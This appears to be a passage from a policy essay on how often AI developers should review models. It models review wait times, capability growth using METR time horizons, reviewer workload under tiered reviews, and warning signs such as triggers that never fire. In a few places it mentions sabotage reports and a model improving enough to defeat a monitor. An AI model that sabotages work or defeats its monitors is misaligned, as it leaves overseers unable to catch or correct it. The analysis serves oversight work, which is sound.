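Staff started using Model A 60 days after a coverage date, so the wait was 180 − 60 + 30 = 150 days. If a change is equally likely to happen on any day, *u* averages *T*/2, and the average wait is *T*/2 + *d*. The wait is longest, at *T* + *d*, when a change happens just after a coverage date.

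With *T* = 180 and *d* = 30, a change waits 120 days on average and 210 at most. Reducing *T* to 90 cuts the average wait to 75 days and the maximum to 120. These values of *T* are roughly the ends of Anthropic's three-to-six-month interval. Publishing a six-monthly report on its coverage date would shorten the wait by only 30 days, and hardly any company could do it.

Off-cycle updates can reduce the average just as much as quarterly reports. Suppose a company keeps its six-monthly reports but recognises half of all risky changes on the day they happen, and reviews those within 30 days. The average wait is then

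½ × 30 + ½ × 120 = 75 days.

The longest wait is still 210 days, because a risky change that nobody recognises isn't reviewed until the next scheduled review. A company that is good at spotting risky changes can therefore manage with a longer interval on average, but it needs the shorter one in case it misses a change.

The averages are too optimistic if changes tend to follow coverage dates. This could happen innocently, for example if staff hold back a new model while they finish a report, then switch it on the following week. Reviewers can check by comparing the date staff first used each model with the coverage dates.

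### How much capabilities grow in the meantime

A 120-day wait is more serious if models improve a lot during it. One way to estimate that improvement is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If horizons double every *D* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*w*/*D*) during a wait of *w* days.

In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. It corrected a measurement error in March. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports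 that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months. That is close to 131 days, which makes 131 a reasonable middle estimate.

| Wait | Case | Growth if *D* = 89 | Growth if *D* = 131 | Growth if *D* = 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Prompt off-cycle update | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 42 days | Model A, release review only | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
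| 75 days | Quarterly reports, average | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 120 days | Six-monthly average, or quarterly maximum | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 150 days | Model A, periodic report only | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 210 days | Six-monthly reports, maximum | 5.1 times | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |

The factors describe progress at the frontier. Model A doesn't improve before its review unless the company trains it further or gives it new tools. But by day 300 the company may well be using a model that can do tasks twice as long as those Model A can do, so a report about Model A would be a poor guide to the company's current risk.

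A developer can also start from the growth it is willing to accept. To stop horizons from more than doubling before a review appears, *T* + *d* must be no more than *D*. If *D* is 131 days and reports take 30 days to publish, the developer needs a report at least every 101 days. Quarterly reports would meet that limit, but six-monthly reports would be too far apart. If *D* is 89 days, the maximum interval falls to 59 days, which is probably too short for a thorough report, so the developer would have to rely on reviews before internal use.

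The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the 1.9 in the table between 1.8 and 2.0. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too.

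METR also has little data on long tasks. In January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

Equal multiples of time horizon don't always mean equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so equal multiples should be a more reliable guide for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

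The largest doubt is whether METR's trends hold for real work, because its earlier tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could do with a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months, which is consistent with METR's slowest trend.

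In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This matters most for forecasts of when a company can hand its research to agents, since that requires reliability. It is less reassuring about sabotage or cyberattacks, where an agent that usually fails can still do serious damage when it succeeds.

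Models also remain weak at some work that requires judgement. In one of METR's new tasks, they had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But recent growth may be faster than the older trends imply, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled.

These factors help a developer choose how often to review, but they don't measure risk directly, so reviewers still have to test each model for dangerous abilities. A model with twice the horizon may be no more dangerous if it has no access to anything important, while a much smaller improvement could let a model defeat a particular monitor.

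### Reviewers' workload

Reviewing every release in full would leave little time for plans and internal models. Tiering should reduce the work by letting later reviewers rely on conclusions from the plan review. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend that the depth of a report on internal use depend on how much the risk has grown, and that developers reuse expensive evaluations that are recent and still valid.

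All the figures in this example are assumptions. The invented developer releases two new base models and ten smaller updates in a year. A full review takes 60 person-days, or six people for two working weeks, and a partial review takes 15. The company also reviews its plan twice a year, which takes 60 person-days each time. Two of the ten updates turn out to need a full review instead of a partial one, which adds 45 person-days for each.

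| Work in one year | Full review of every release | Tiered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plan reviews | None | 2 × 60 = 120 |
| New base models | 2 × 60 = 120 | 2 × 60 = 120 |
| Updates | 10 × 60 = 600 | 10 × 15 = 150 |
| Extra work on two updates | None | 2 × 45 = 90 |
| Total person-days | 720 | 480 |

Tiering saves 240 person-days, enough for full reviews of four internal models like Model B. Periodic reports add the same work to both columns. That work could be considerable, since Anthropic's first Risk Report ran to more than 100 pages.

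The result depends most on how many updates need a full review after all. If a share *q* of them do, the tiered total is 390 + 450*q* person-days, so tiering saves work as long as *q* is below about 73%. If a fifth of updates need a full review, tiering saves an average of 36 person-days per update, and a developer needs at least four updates a year to make up for the time spent on plan reviews. A developer with only one or two updates a year would spend more time under tiering, although it might still want to review its plan for other reasons.

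Tiering helps even more when releases come close together, as OpenAI's three did in September 2026. Full reviews of all three, at two weeks each, would have kept a six-person team busy for six weeks. If two of the releases had needed only partial reviews, the team would have finished in three weeks.

A mistake in the plan review affects every partial review that relies on it, so the developer should spend some of the saved time fully reviewing one or two updates chosen at random. If those full reviews find problems that the partial ones missed, the partial reviews are too shallow.

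### Signs that a schedule is failing

A company may hold every review on time and still learn little. One warning sign is a trigger for off-cycle updates that never fires. Perhaps nothing has happened that should set it off, but the company may also have set the threshold too high or have nobody watching for it. Suppose reviewers expect about three events a year that should set off the trigger. If such events occur independently, the chance of a year without any is *e*^(−3), or about 5%, so a year in which the trigger never fires is a good reason to investigate. The company can also apply the trigger to the previous year's models and incidents and count how often it would have fired.

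Triggers that depend on a difficult judgement are the most likely to fail to go off. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a good solution because people can agree much more easily on whether one model is more capable than another. Anthropic's current policy mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding precautions, but it doesn't set any.

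A second sign is a release date that the company fixes before the review starts. Companies need a date to plan a launch, and a provisional one is harmless if the reviewers can still move it. If Model A's release review takes 14 days and the company allows 10 more to fix any problems, the review has to start by day 168. A company that starts it on day 185 has probably already decided to release the model. Boards can ask for a list of past release reviews, with the release date planned at the start of each and the actual release date. If no review has ever changed a release date, who could use a model, or its safeguards, then either every model was ready or the reviewers had no influence. The list should occasionally include a decision like OpenAI's not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

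Companies may also soften a safety goal when they are about to miss it. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Other changes are reasonable. In April 2026 the company met its goal of launching experimental security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. It also retired its unfinished alignment goal after the deadline, which looks much worse. To tell these cases apart, reviewers need the old wording, the reason for the change and the number of days between the change and the deadline. Any change in the last month or so before a goal is due should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for meeting it.

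Finally, a review achieves little if no one has to respond to its findings. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to recommend ways to reduce risk, but its rules for outside review don't require executives to respond. By contrast, it promises to promptly investigate staff complaints about breaches of the policy, correct confirmed problems and update the board every quarter. It also plans to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. That check doesn't cover the substance of its decisions, so Anthropic could pass it without responding to good recommendations.

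The company could extend its complaints procedure to cover reviewers' findings. Each finding would go to a named executive, who would have perhaps 30 days to either accept it and set a date for the fix, or reject it and give reasons in writing. The board would see how long the oldest finding had gone unanswered. It should also count a finding as open until someone has checked the fix.
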